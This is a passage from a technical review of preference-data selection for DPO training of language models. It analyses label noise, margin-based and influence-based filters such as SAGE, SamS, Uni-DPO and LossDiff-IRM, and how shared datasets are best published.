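| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |

With 10% label noise, keeping only the confident errors would leave a training set with mostly wrong labels. Dropping the confident errors would cut the noise among the remaining pairs from 10% to about 4.5%, but also remove 450 correct pairs. With 1% noise, dropping them would remove 60 wrong pairs and 495 correct ones, and those correct pairs are the ones the policy most needs to learn. At these rates, half of the confident errors are mislabeled when label noise is about 7.7%.

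A curator could estimate these numbers by rechecking a few hundred labels, some from the confident errors and some from the rest. Training on the confident errors may stop helping even before half their labels are wrong, since a bad update can hurt more than a good one helps.

No one has tested this explanation directly. Wu and colleagues also used different losses, models and benchmarks from Gao and colleagues, and scored their pairs at different times. The simplest test would be to swap the labels of 5%, 10% and 20% of the mathematics pairs, then train once with SAGE and once with a rule that drops the pairs with the lowest margins. If label quality explains the conflict, SAGE's advantage should shrink as the noise increases and be gone by 20%.

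### When a negative margin becomes a warning

A negative margin is more informative later in training. Soon after the start, a few unrelated updates can push a correctly labeled pair's margin below zero. As training continues, the policy should learn the preferences that most pairs share, so the margin will usually become positive again if the policy can learn that pair.

Another invented example shows how quickly the evidence can build up. The policy doesn't train on the pairs in this example, and 10% of them are mislabelled. On average, the margins of correct pairs rise by 0.01 per step and those of mislabelled pairs fall by 0.01. Each step also adds random noise to each margin, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

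| Step | Correct pairs below zero | Mislabelled pairs below zero | Share of negative margins that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 69% | 20% |
| 100 | 16% | 84% | 37% |
| 400 | 2% | 98% | 83% |

The steady trend grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random movement grows only with the square root of that number. At step 25, four out of five negative margins belong to correctly labelled pairs, but by step 400 most belong to mislabelled ones.

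This works less well for pairs in the training set. Over several epochs, the policy may memorize a wrong label, and the pair then no longer shows up as a confident error. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each pair with models that never trained on it.

A persistently negative margin doesn't prove that the label is wrong. If the model can't do long addition, the margin on a correctly labeled arithmetic pair may stay below zero throughout the run. Scoring the pair with a larger model can help. If the larger model learns to order the pair correctly, the smaller one probably lacked the ability. If the margin stays negative there too, the label is worth rechecking, although the larger model may have the same weakness.

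A program can check whether the label is right for an arithmetic problem. If two answers differ in tone, a curator would need several more people to compare them, and an even split would mean that neither label is clearly right.

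## What filtering once can and cannot settle

Filtering preference pairs once is safer when the criterion doesn't depend on the model being trained. If a program finds that an answer to an arithmetic problem is wrong, that answer is wrong for every model that might train on it. A pair's margin, however, depends on the policy and the checkpoint, so a pair with a negative margin may have a positive one after more training or in another model.

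| Criterion | What a curator needs | Does the result change with the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | The texts | No |
| Same final answer in both responses | An answer checker | No |
| Broken or cut-off text | The texts | No |
| Verified label error | A program or repeated human checks | No |
| Judge or reward-model score | A fixed scoring model | No, but the benefit of high-scoring pairs can change |
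| Margin, loss or gradient size | The policy, and often a reference model | Yes |
| Difficulty for a model | One or more trained models | Yes |

### Faults in the data itself

Wu and colleagues started with 3,000 mathematics pairs from Light-R1, an open project on reasoning models, and kept 1,659 after removing only repeated questions and pairs whose two responses had the same final answer. Neither fault depends on the model being trained, so the same filtering would keep the same pairs for any other model, or halfway through training.

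What counts as a fault still depends on the dataset's purpose. If two solutions reach the same answer, the pair can't teach a model which answer is right, but it could teach it to explain its working clearly. Two copies of a comparison may be separate judgements by two annotators, and merging them into one entry with a vote count keeps more information than deleting one. If a recheck shows that a label is the wrong way round, the pair can be kept by swapping the responses.

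Some faults belong to the whole dataset and not to any single pair. To avoid paying for a judge, developers sometimes have a larger model write every chosen response and a smaller one write every rejected response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that style can then give away the label. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both responses or neither have it, will be right with probability

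1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2.

If the preferred answers come from a larger model that uses bullet points 80% of the time, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that uses them 30% of the time, guessing the preferred answer from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. The policy can then lower its loss by learning to write bullet points, whether or not they improve the answer. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference in style stays the same. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics but fewer in programming, the differences may cancel across the dataset while headings still predict the label within each subject.

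Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, on an existing dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When only two models wrote the responses, the score fell by 0.1 points on average across several pairs of models. The labelling method also differed between the two setups, but adding more writers without a judge still recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested.

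A curator can detect this fault without the policy by training a simple classifier to predict the labels from style alone. Removing individual pairs won't easily fix it, since each pair may look fine on its own. Wu and colleagues' mathematics pairs could have a similar problem, because one small model wrote all the rejected responses they added.

### Scores from judges and reward models

A filter that uses a judge's stored scores always selects the same pairs, but those pairs may help one model more than another. Zhang and colleagues tested two such filters on UltraFeedback. Both selected pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores, but one used scores from GPT-4 and the other used scores from a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows each model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts after DPO, compared with the same model before preference training.

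| Model | Share of pairs kept | All pairs | Random pairs | GPT-4 filter | Reward-model filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 81.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The GPT-4 filter helped three of the models but made no difference to Qwen3-8B or Pythia-2.8B. On Vicuna-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, Qwen3-8B's win rate fell from 62.1% to 52.2% with this filter, but the test has only 80 prompts, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The reward-model filter raised the AlpacaEval win rate for all five models, by 4 to 7 points.

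These results compare different models, not stages of one training run. The benefit of a fixed set of pairs can also change within a run. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the pairs generated by Llama became the better choice for Zephyr only after a round of other training.

External scores also conflict with each other. *Less is More* examined pairs selected for having the largest possible difference between their responses' scores under a strong reward model. Some of these pairs were ambiguous under a second reward model that did about equally well on a standard benchmark.

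Another approach uses the reward model to score prompts instead of pairs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) samples several responses to each prompt from the starting policy. The reward model then gives the probability that each response would beat each of the others, and the variance of those probabilities is the prompt's score. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the answers are nearly all alike, while a request for help hacking a computer gets answers ranging from refusals to instructions and so scores high. DPO on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance worked better than DPO on all of them.

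The theory behind this score is less informative about later training. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on a prompt's DPO gradient from its variance, but they have to add error terms because the score uses the starting policy and a fixed reward model. One of these terms is six times a distance that measures, from 0 to 1, how much the policy's responses have changed since the start. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so this term alone is larger than any possible variance once the distance passes about 0.04. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a low-variance prompt becoming useful later.

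### Large margins or small ones?

*Less is More* favours large margins because wrong labels make a model's preferences too weak. Suppose people prefer one kind of response 90% of the time, but annotators swap a fifth of the labels. The labels then favour that kind 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the log-odds the model learns fall from 2.2 to about 1.0. Pairs with large margins are less likely to be mislabelled. Selecting them also makes the preferences in the data look stronger than they are, which offsets the weakening.

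To find these pairs, the researchers train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the dataset and use it to compute every pair's margin. They also compute external margins, which are differences between a reward model's scores for the two responses. They convert each margin to a probability between 0 and 1, then combine two probabilities p and q as

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

If one source gives a pair 0.9 and the other gives it 0, the combined score is 0, so one very low score is enough to reject the pair. Moderate disagreement matters less, since scores of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, the same as two scores of 0.6. Models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback than when trained on the full dataset.

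*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* does the opposite and keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. The margins come from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already had preference training, with its earlier version as the reference model. The researchers then trained a different model, Tulu3-SFT, on the selected pairs.

The paper justifies its selection rule by claiming that the gradient weight is highest at a margin of zero, but the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. The paper also calls negative margins undesirable, yet its ranking puts the most negative ones first. If the Llama model gives more than 10% of the pairs a negative margin, every pair in the selected 10% is one of that model's confident errors. The gradient weights also depend on the model being trained, not on Llama. When Tulu3-SFT starts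 DPO with a copy of itself as the reference model, all its gradient weights are one half, whatever margins Llama assigned.

The rule may work even if this justification for it is wrong. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four datasets. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three have synthetic labels. The column for the easiest pairs comes from Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, restricted to 10% of the data.

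| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Easiest 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 19.9% |

The small-margin rule beat random selection on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling alone, so any one of these gains could be chance. The four gains together are somewhat better evidence because all are positive. Beating the full dataset is weaker evidence for the rule, because a random 10% of Skywork also beat the full set, by 1.5 points.

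A small subset can also leave out whole skills. When reward models were trained on the same kinds of subsets, the small-margin rule lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4% on Skywork. A random 10% of the pairs gave 63.4%, so most of the loss probably came from having fewer pairs.

Differences in the data can't fully explain why one team favours large margins and the other small ones, since both tested their rules on 10% of UltraFeedback. Label quality probably explains much of the disagreement over confident errors, but there is little evidence that it explains the disagreement over margins. If it were the main cause, the small-margin rule should have improved results much more on some datasets than on others, unless their labels are about equally reliable.

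The models that computed the margins are a more likely cause. A small model trained briefly on a sample of the data will mostly give large margins to preferences that are easy to learn. In a strong model that has finished preference training, a small or negative margin can reflect a subtle distinction, an unusual taste or a wrong label. The large-margin rule also uses external scores, so it isn't simply the reverse of the small-margin rule. *Less is More* found only a weak correlation between external margins and the small model's margins, and some pairs with large positive margins in the small model had strongly negative external margins.

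The easiest 10% of pairs never beat a random 10%, but this may not count against choosing pairs with large margins. Gao and colleagues kept half the pairs, and the easiest tenth may contain little that a model still needs to learn. A fair comparison would test both rules with the same scoring model, training settings and target model, and include random subsets of the same size.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* (2025) combines external margins with the policy's own in a score called alignment potential. The two can complement each other, since a large external margin suggests that the label is reliable and a small policy margin suggests that the policy hasn't learned the preference yet. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the score raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.9% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B. Because the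 score includes the policy's own margin, it can still go out of date as the policy trains.

### Does each model need its own selection?

The small-margin paper describes good preference data as model-agnostic, meaning that one selection can serve many models. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that a pair can help one model and harm another. Their selection rule, LossDiff-IRM, therefore scores the pairs using the model that will be trained on them.

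LossDiff is a pair's loss under the policy minus its loss under an auxiliary model. The policy is first trained on all the training pairs for one epoch as a warm-up, and the auxiliary model is trained on held-out pairs. A positive LossDiff means that training on the held-out pairs also helped with the pair being scored.

If the auxiliary model were the policy after one small step on the held-out pairs, LossDiff would be proportional to the influence score. Influence depends on an inner product of two gradients, which is the same in either order, so a step on the held-out pairs lowers a training pair's loss as much as a step on that pair would lower the held-out loss. The real auxiliary model is trained for many steps, so the match is only approximate. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between LossDiff and influence reached 0.80.

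IRM (implicit reward margin) is the ordinary DPO margin. The rule keeps pairs in the middle range on both measures, consistent with the earlier finding that pairs with middling influence were the best to train on. The policy then trains on the selected pairs for two epochs. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for the full rule and for filtering on each measure alone.

| Model | All pairs | Middle margins | Middle LossDiff | Both |
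|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 63.9% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2% | 74.4% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 85.2% |

Filtering by margin alone raised the win rates of the Pythia models by 5 to 9 points but didn't help the two larger models. Size may not be the reason, because the larger models were also trained with LoRA and scored by a different judge. LossDiff helped all five models, so a curator with some trusted held-out pairs has a better basis for a one-time filter than one with only margins.

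The full rule selected more of the same pairs for two Pythia models than for models from different families, which shows that the scores depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that data quality depends on the model too, but two different selections may work equally well.

Another of their tests suggests that this can happen. For Pythia-410M, they also selected pairs by exact influence and got an AlpacaEval win rate of 86.2%, close to the 85.2% from LossDiff-IRM. In other small models, the pairs selected by both methods after one epoch made up 77% to 78% of the smaller selection. The two methods probably selected some different pairs for Pythia-410M too, with little effect on the win rate.

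A more direct test would train each model on the pairs selected for another. If Llama did much worse with Qwen's selection than with its own, publishing a single filtered dataset for everyone would be a mistake. Some evidence suggests that selections transfer. *Less is More* found a strong correlation between margins from Llama models with one and three billion parameters, and the work on the small-margin rule used one model to choose pairs for another. But the models in both cases were closely related, since Tulu3-SFT also comes from the Llama family.

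The pairs that a filter drops may still be useful. Training only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped improved both models on AlpacaEval, with win rates against their starting models of 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench was 46.9%, but that benchmark has so few prompts that the result is hard to distinguish from 50%.

### Why a one-time filter can still work

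LossDiff-IRM selects pairs only once, yet training on the pairs it selected beat training on all of them for every model in the table, by about 7 to 12 points averaged over four chat benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that a one-time filter can be worth using even if the value of pairs changes during training.

One reason may be that the filter is lenient. If early and late scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, a filter that keeps only the top tenth loses most of the pairs that later rank in the top tenth. A filter that drops only the lowest 20% loses about 9% of the pairs that later rank in the top half. Utility drift is a much bigger problem when selecting a tiny subset than when removing only the worst pairs.

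Some low scores also reflect lasting problems. More training won't correct a wrong label, even though it will change the pair's margin. So an early score can lead to the right decision about that pair even when the ranking as a whole would change later.

Another possible reason is that training on all the pairs is a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues held out 12,227 pairs from the same dataset. When Qwen3-8B trained on only those pairs, its AlpacaEval win rate was 67.8%, compared with 63.9% when it trained on the full training set of 48,908 pairs. The full set probably contains many redundant or unhelpful pairs, which makes it easier for a filter to help. But LossDiff-IRM also beat random subsets of the same size by wide margins, so selecting fewer pairs at random wouldn't produce the whole gain.

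The gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers tuned the cut-offs for each measure, and they plot the effect of different cut-offs on the same four benchmarks they use for their main results.

The rule also works with imperfect held-out labels. After the researchers swapped 40% of those labels, Llama-3.1-8B still reached 80.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 78.4% when trained on all pairs. At a margin of zero, swapping a pair's labels reverses its gradient without changing its size. Swapping 40% of the labels at random therefore reduces the average held-out gradient to a fifth of its size (0.6 − 0.4) but, with thousands of pairs, leaves its direction roughly the same. Labels with consistent errors would do more harm because they would change the direction.

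A single run with LossDiff-IRM takes more training than a run on all the pairs. Training on all 48,908 pairs for two epochs takes about 98,000 pair updates. LossDiff-IRM takes about 124,000, with 49,000 for the warm-up, 12,000 for one epoch on the held-out pairs, and 63,000 for two epochs on the 64% that the rule keeps. A developer saves computation only by reusing the selection, for example to try several learning rates.

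None of this shows whether scoring the pairs again would work even better. Like margins alone, LossDiff-IRM estimates influence less accurately as training goes on. For Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM and those selected by exact influence fell from 77% after the first epoch to 67% after the fifth. Later scores may reflect the current policy but be less accurate at identifying which pairs would help it.

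### One round of selection or several?

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares selecting pairs once with selecting them after every epoch. Its method, GAP-DPO, trains a model to write like a particular user. For each prompt, a version of LLaMA2-7B writes ten candidate responses. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, then scores each candidate by its similarity to what the user wrote.

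The method considers every pair of candidates and keeps the one with the highest value of

(1 − σ(m)) × (q₊ − q₋),

where q₊ and q₋ are the ROUGE scores of the better and worse responses. The first factor is a gradient weight, and the margin m in it can come from an earlier or auxiliary model. By default, the researchers select once and train on the same pairs for several epochs. In the alternative version, they generate and score new candidates after each epoch. On the two datasets where they compared the versions, repeated selection had no clear advantage, and they warn that it may make training less stable.

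This is useful evidence for selecting pairs once when the quality score is fixed and specific to the task. It doesn't settle whether to re-score a fixed dataset, because the version that repeated the selection also changed the responses. Both versions also kept one pair for every prompt, so the test couldn't show whether early filtering loses prompts that would have become useful later.

The policy also had little effect on the choice of pairs. Jin and colleagues tested a simpler version of the score that uses only the difference in ROUGE. Adding the gradient weight, which depends on the policy, raised the final ROUGE-1 score from 0.251 to 0.264 on news headlines, but by less than 0.003 on each of the other three tasks. If the fixed part of a score mostly determines which pairs are chosen, updating the other part can't help much. A filter that uses only margins has no fixed part, so the result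 may not apply to it.

### What to publish with a shared dataset

A developer who filters pairs for one model can test whether the filter helped that model. The publisher of a shared dataset doesn't know which models will train on it, or for what purpose, so deleting pairs because of one model's scores is much riskier. It makes sense to delete pairs only for faults that don't depend on which model is being trained, such as exact copies and broken text, and to list how many were removed for each reason. Publishers should correct verified label errors where they can. They may also have to remove private or illegal material, whatever its training value.

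Margins, difficulty estimates and judge scores can go in extra columns. To interpret a margin, a user needs to know the model and checkpoint that produced it, the reference model, the value of β, and any length correction. The user also needs to know whether the scoring model had already trained on the pair, since that usually raises the margin. For a judge's score, the record should include the judge's version and instructions.

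Publishers should also name the model that wrote each response. Otherwise, it is harder to trace the kind of bias that Curci and colleagues describe, or to tell which pairs are off-policy for a given model.

UltraFeedback shows why it helps to keep more than the final pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4 rated four responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Researchers can use these ratings to form different pairs from those in the version that Zhang and colleagues used, or to filter by the difference in scores, which they couldn't do with only a filtered set of pairs.

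Users often have enough compute to score pairs themselves. LossDiff-IRM took about two and a quarter hours on one data-centre GPU to score 48,908 pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, not counting the training of the two models it needs. But users can score only the pairs they have, so publishers should release low-scoring pairs in a separate file, labelled with the rule that excluded them. Someone training a mathematics model could then restore the hard problems that a filter tuned for chat had removed.

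## Re-scoring pairs while the model trains

A developer who doesn't trust an early filter can keep scoring the pairs as the policy changes. SAGE, by Wu and colleagues, scores pairs at intervals and trains on the highest-scoring ones. SamS, by Huang and colleagues, chooses pairs within every batch. Uni-DPO keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. All three did better than ordinary training in their developers' tests, but it is harder to tell whether repeated scoring was the reason.

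### SAGE: scoring a pool just before training on it

SAGE divides the dataset into non-overlapping pools, with more hard pairs in the later ones. It scores every pair in one pool with a forward pass of the current policy, ranks the pairs, and trains the policy only on the top share γ. It then scores the next pool with the updated policy. The default interval is 25 steps, and γ falls from 100% to 40% over training.

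At the default batch size of 16, 25 steps use 400 pairs. If a pool holds 400 pairs, SAGE trains on all of them at the start. Near the end, it trains on 160 and skips the other 240 in that pass. The score ranks pairs only by length before the first update, but keeping every pair at first prevents that ranking from affecting which pairs are used.

Because the pools don't overlap, SAGE scores each pair only once per pass through the data. It therefore differs from a one-time filter mainly in that it scores a pair shortly before the policy might train on it, rather than before the whole run.

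Wu and colleagues compared SAGE with other selection methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using eight mathematics tests. The last column of the table leaves out two very small tests, AIME24 with 30 competition problems and AMC23 with 40.

| Method (one run each) | Average, eight tests | Average, six larger tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.53 | 42.08 |
| All pairs | 36.03 | 42.62 |
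| Random subset | 35.43 | 42.52 |
| Static gradient ranking | 35.69 | 42.87 |
| Dynamic loss selection | 36.34 | 43.17 |
| Gradient similarity | 36.58 | 43.48 |
| SAGE | 37.46 | 43.70 |

Solving one more AIME24 problem adds 0.4 points to the average over eight tests. SAGE leads dynamic loss selection by 1.1 points, and one problem on each of the two small tests accounts for 0.7 points of that lead.

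The five-seed comparison with full data is more reliable. SAGE averaged 37.3 ± 0.6, full data 36.1 ± 0.6 and a random subset of the same size 35.3 ± 0.8 (± is the standard deviation across seeds). A paired test of SAGE against full data gave p ≈ 0.008, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.9 points for the gain. So SAGE probably helps this model a little.

The other selection methods had only one run each. If their scores vary between seeds as much as SAGE's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, so SAGE's 0.9-point lead over gradient similarity could easily be chance.

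Three other models also did better with SAGE than with full data, again in single runs. The gains were 1.65 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 2.40 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.97 for Qwen3-4B. Without the two small tests, the gains shrink to 0.81, 0.85 and 0.33. It is encouraging that all three gains are positive, but much of the 7-billion-parameter model's apparent gain comes from five competition problems.

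### What SAGE's curvature term can change

SAGE gives each response its own p, which is close to 1 when the policy has already moved that response in the desired direction. As with the score for whole pairs, dividing (1 − p)² by the curvature can't change the order of the responses, because the score always falls as p rises, with or without the division. Wu and colleagues nevertheless attribute SAGE's success partly to dividing by curvature.

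It can still change the order of pairs, because SAGE adds the terms of the two responses and divides the sum by their total length. In this invented example, both pairs have the same length, and r_c and r_r are the β-scaled log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses.

| Pair | r_c | r_r | Sum without curvature | Sum with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 1 | 1.07 | 5.4 |
| Y | −2 | −1 | 0.85 | 7.8 |

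Adding the curvature term changes the top-ranked pair from X to Y. This happens because Y's chosen response has lost a lot of probability, and dividing by curvature makes that one response dominate the sum.

The term makes hardly any difference when the log-ratios are small. Apart from a constant factor, the two versions of a response's term differ by about r²/4, where r is the log-ratio, which is only 0.01 at r = 0.2. SAGE should therefore rank the pairs almost identically with or without the term early in training.

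Removing it had a larger measured effect than this suggests. The table shows how scores changed when Wu and colleagues removed parts of SAGE, with one run per version. The last row shows how much two SAGE runs typically differ by chance, calculated from the spread across five seeds.

| Part removed | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool construction | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
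| Selection within pools | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Gradient term | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Curvature term | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Typical chance difference | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Removing the curvature term lowered test scores about as much as removing the selection step altogether. Scores fell on all four tests, by 1.4 to 2.1 times the typical chance difference. But all four scores come from the same trained model, so one poor run could lower them together. Another possible explanation is that the version without curvature used 1 − p instead of its square, which would make the pair scores less sensitive to the log-ratios and more sensitive to length. The drops from removing pool construction are all within the range of chance.

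The evidence on gradient spikes has a similar gap. Spikes occurred in 21% of steps with high-curvature pairs, against 5% with the low-curvature pairs that SAGE kept. Wu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss along each pair's gradient direction at steps 50, 150 and 250, and treated the top quarter of pairs as high-curvature. They counted a step as a spike if its gradient norm was more than twice the running median over 20 steps.

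This is good evidence that high-curvature pairs are associated with spikes, but weaker evidence that SAGE's score can find them. The measured curvature depends partly on the length of the margin's gradient, while the score uses only the p values and the number of tokens. A more direct test would be to count how many of the high-curvature pairs SAGE drops.

Response length could explain some of the smoother training. A long solution's log-probability is a sum over many tokens, so its gradient may well be larger. SAGE lowers the scores of long pairs by dividing by their token count. If all log-ratios lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum in the score varies by a factor of at most 2.7, while reasoning solutions can differ in length by much more. All the ablations keep the length division, so they don't show how well a rule that simply prefers short pairs would do.

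### SamS: learning which half of a batch to use

SamS selects pairs with a scheduler, which consists of two small neural networks that train alongside the policy. In each round, SamS runs the policy on a batch of 64 pairs and computes their losses. It uses these losses to evaluate the previous round's selection and update the scheduler. The scheduler then estimates a reward for each of the 64 pairs from the policy's internal activations, and the policy takes a gradient step on the 32 pairs with the highest estimates.

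One network predicts the reward, and the other predicts the first network's error. SamS adds the two predictions, so that it sometimes tries pairs whose reward the first network may have underestimated. Once it has observed the result, it calculates the reward as

reward = w σ(R_batch) + (1 − w) σ(R_pair),

where w sets the balance between the two parts:

R_batch = (A − B) / max(A, B)

R_pair = g(m) + 1 − g(log π(c|x))

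A is the sum of e^loss over the old batch before the update, and B is the same sum over the next batch after the update. The function g rescales values to between 0 and 1.

R_batch is meant to show whether the policy improved, but it compares two different batches. Since e^loss equals 1 + e^(−m), one pair with a very negative margin can dominate a batch's sum. Suppose all 64 pairs in the old batch have a margin of zero, so their sum, A, is 128. If the next batch has 63 such pairs and one with a margin of −4, its sum, B, is about 182 and R_batch is −0.30, even though the policy may not have become worse. SamS also gives the same R_batch to every pair it selected from a batch, so R_batch can only help the scheduler by revealing patterns across many batches.

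R_pair distinguishes between pairs in a batch by favouring large margins, which Huang and colleagues justify as a way to avoid ambiguous and mislabelled pairs. But SAGE generally favours small or negative margins. The difference in data may help explain this conflict, because SAGE's mathematics labels come from checked answers, while SamS was built for noisier conversational preferences.

The other part of R_pair favours chosen responses to which the policy assigns low probability. It uses total log-probability, so long responses will tend to score higher. Both parts can be computed from the forward pass, so a simpler baseline could rank pairs by R_pair without a scheduler. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much the networks add.

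The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models.

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, random half of each batch | DPO with SamS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 or 1.7 points. Mistral's gain of 6.8 points over ordinary DPO is therefore fairly convincing, but Llama's gain of 1.9 could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues say their results are averages over ten seeds, but the tables don't show the spread. Mistral's raw win rate rose by more, from 24.9% to 36.2%, so part of that improvement probably came from longer answers. A reward that favours long chosen responses could have contributed to this.

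Tests on held-out preference pairs were more consistent. For Pythia-2.8B, SamS raised accuracy from 64.3% to 67.1% on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 67.6% to 70.0% on SHP. Both test sets have thousands of pairs, so sampling error is about half a point or less. After the researchers swapped 20% of the training labels in the dialogue data, accuracy was about 58% with DPO and 64% with SamS.

Keeping fewer pairs didn't always help. On the dialogue data, accuracy was 68% when SamS kept three quarters of each batch, 67% when it kept half, and 63% when it kept a quarter. Training on every pair gave 64%. Removing the exploration network lowered accuracy from 67% to 65% when SamS kept half of each batch.

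These results suggest that SamS can avoid some harmful pairs. They are weaker evidence of utility drift, because a good one-time filter could also remove mislabelled pairs.

### Uni-DPO: changing weights instead of dropping pairs

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, train on every pair but multiply its loss by two weights. One depends on the quality scores of the responses, S_c and S_r, which can come from people, a strong language model or a reward model:

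quality weight = σ(0.7 × (S_c − S_r)).

The other changes with the policy:

performance weight = [1 − σ(s)]³, where s = (β/|c|) log π(c|x) − (β/|r|) log π(r|x) − τ.

The score s has the same form as SimPO's, with a fixed target τ, so the performance weight is SimPO's gradient weight cubed and can differ between pairs before the first update. Uni-DPO also corrects the ordinary DPO margin for response length.

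A quality gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.80, and equal scores give 0.50. Peng and colleagues say that this weight filters out uncertain pairs, but if the chosen response always has the higher score, no pair falls below half weight, so the quality weight can at most double one pair's influence relative to another's.

The performance weight has a much wider range. Because it depends on the policy, it also contributes to the gradient, and before the quality weight the full multiplier is

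[1 − σ(s)]³ × [1 − σ(m) − 3σ(s) log σ(m)].

The table compares this with the ordinary gradient weight, using the same length-corrected margin for both. Its numbers apply when τ is 0.8, one of the values the researchers used, and the reference model gives both responses the same average log-probability per token.

| Margin m | Ordinary gradient weight | Performance weight | Uni-DPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
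| −1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Uni-DPO reduces a learned pair's influence much more steeply than usual. As the margin rises from 0 to 2, the ordinary weight falls to about a quarter of its starting value, while the Uni-DPO multiplier falls to about a seventieth. The learned pair is then nearly removed from training, but it can regain its weight if updates on other pairs lower its margin.

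DPO can make chosen responses less probable. A third component adds a loss term that pushes the probability of a high-quality chosen response back up if it falls below its probability under the reference model.

Peng and colleagues use separate weights for quality and performance because the two can differ. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the Spearman correlation between the quality gap and the margin on held-out pairs was only 0.08, so the policy could have learned a pair with a large quality gap very well or hardly at all.

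In mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math averaged 42.1% with DPO, 45.7% with SimPO and 49.5% with Uni-DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.6%, 53.7% and 56.8%, respectively. These averages include AIME24 and AMC23, but without them Uni-DPO still leads DPO by 5.5 points on the smaller model and 5.3 on the larger. The gains are large, but each comes from one training run and one evaluation, and the seed variation measured for SAGE may not apply to these models.

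Uni-DPO makes several changes at once, so the total gain doesn't show how much the evolving weight contributes. An ablation on two Llama-3-8B models helps separate the effects of these changes. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Full Uni-DPO | 23.8% | 47.2% |
| No quality weight | 19.7% | 44.7% |
| No performance weight | 22.1% | 44.2% |
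| No length correction | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| No extra loss term | 22.4% | 46.2% |

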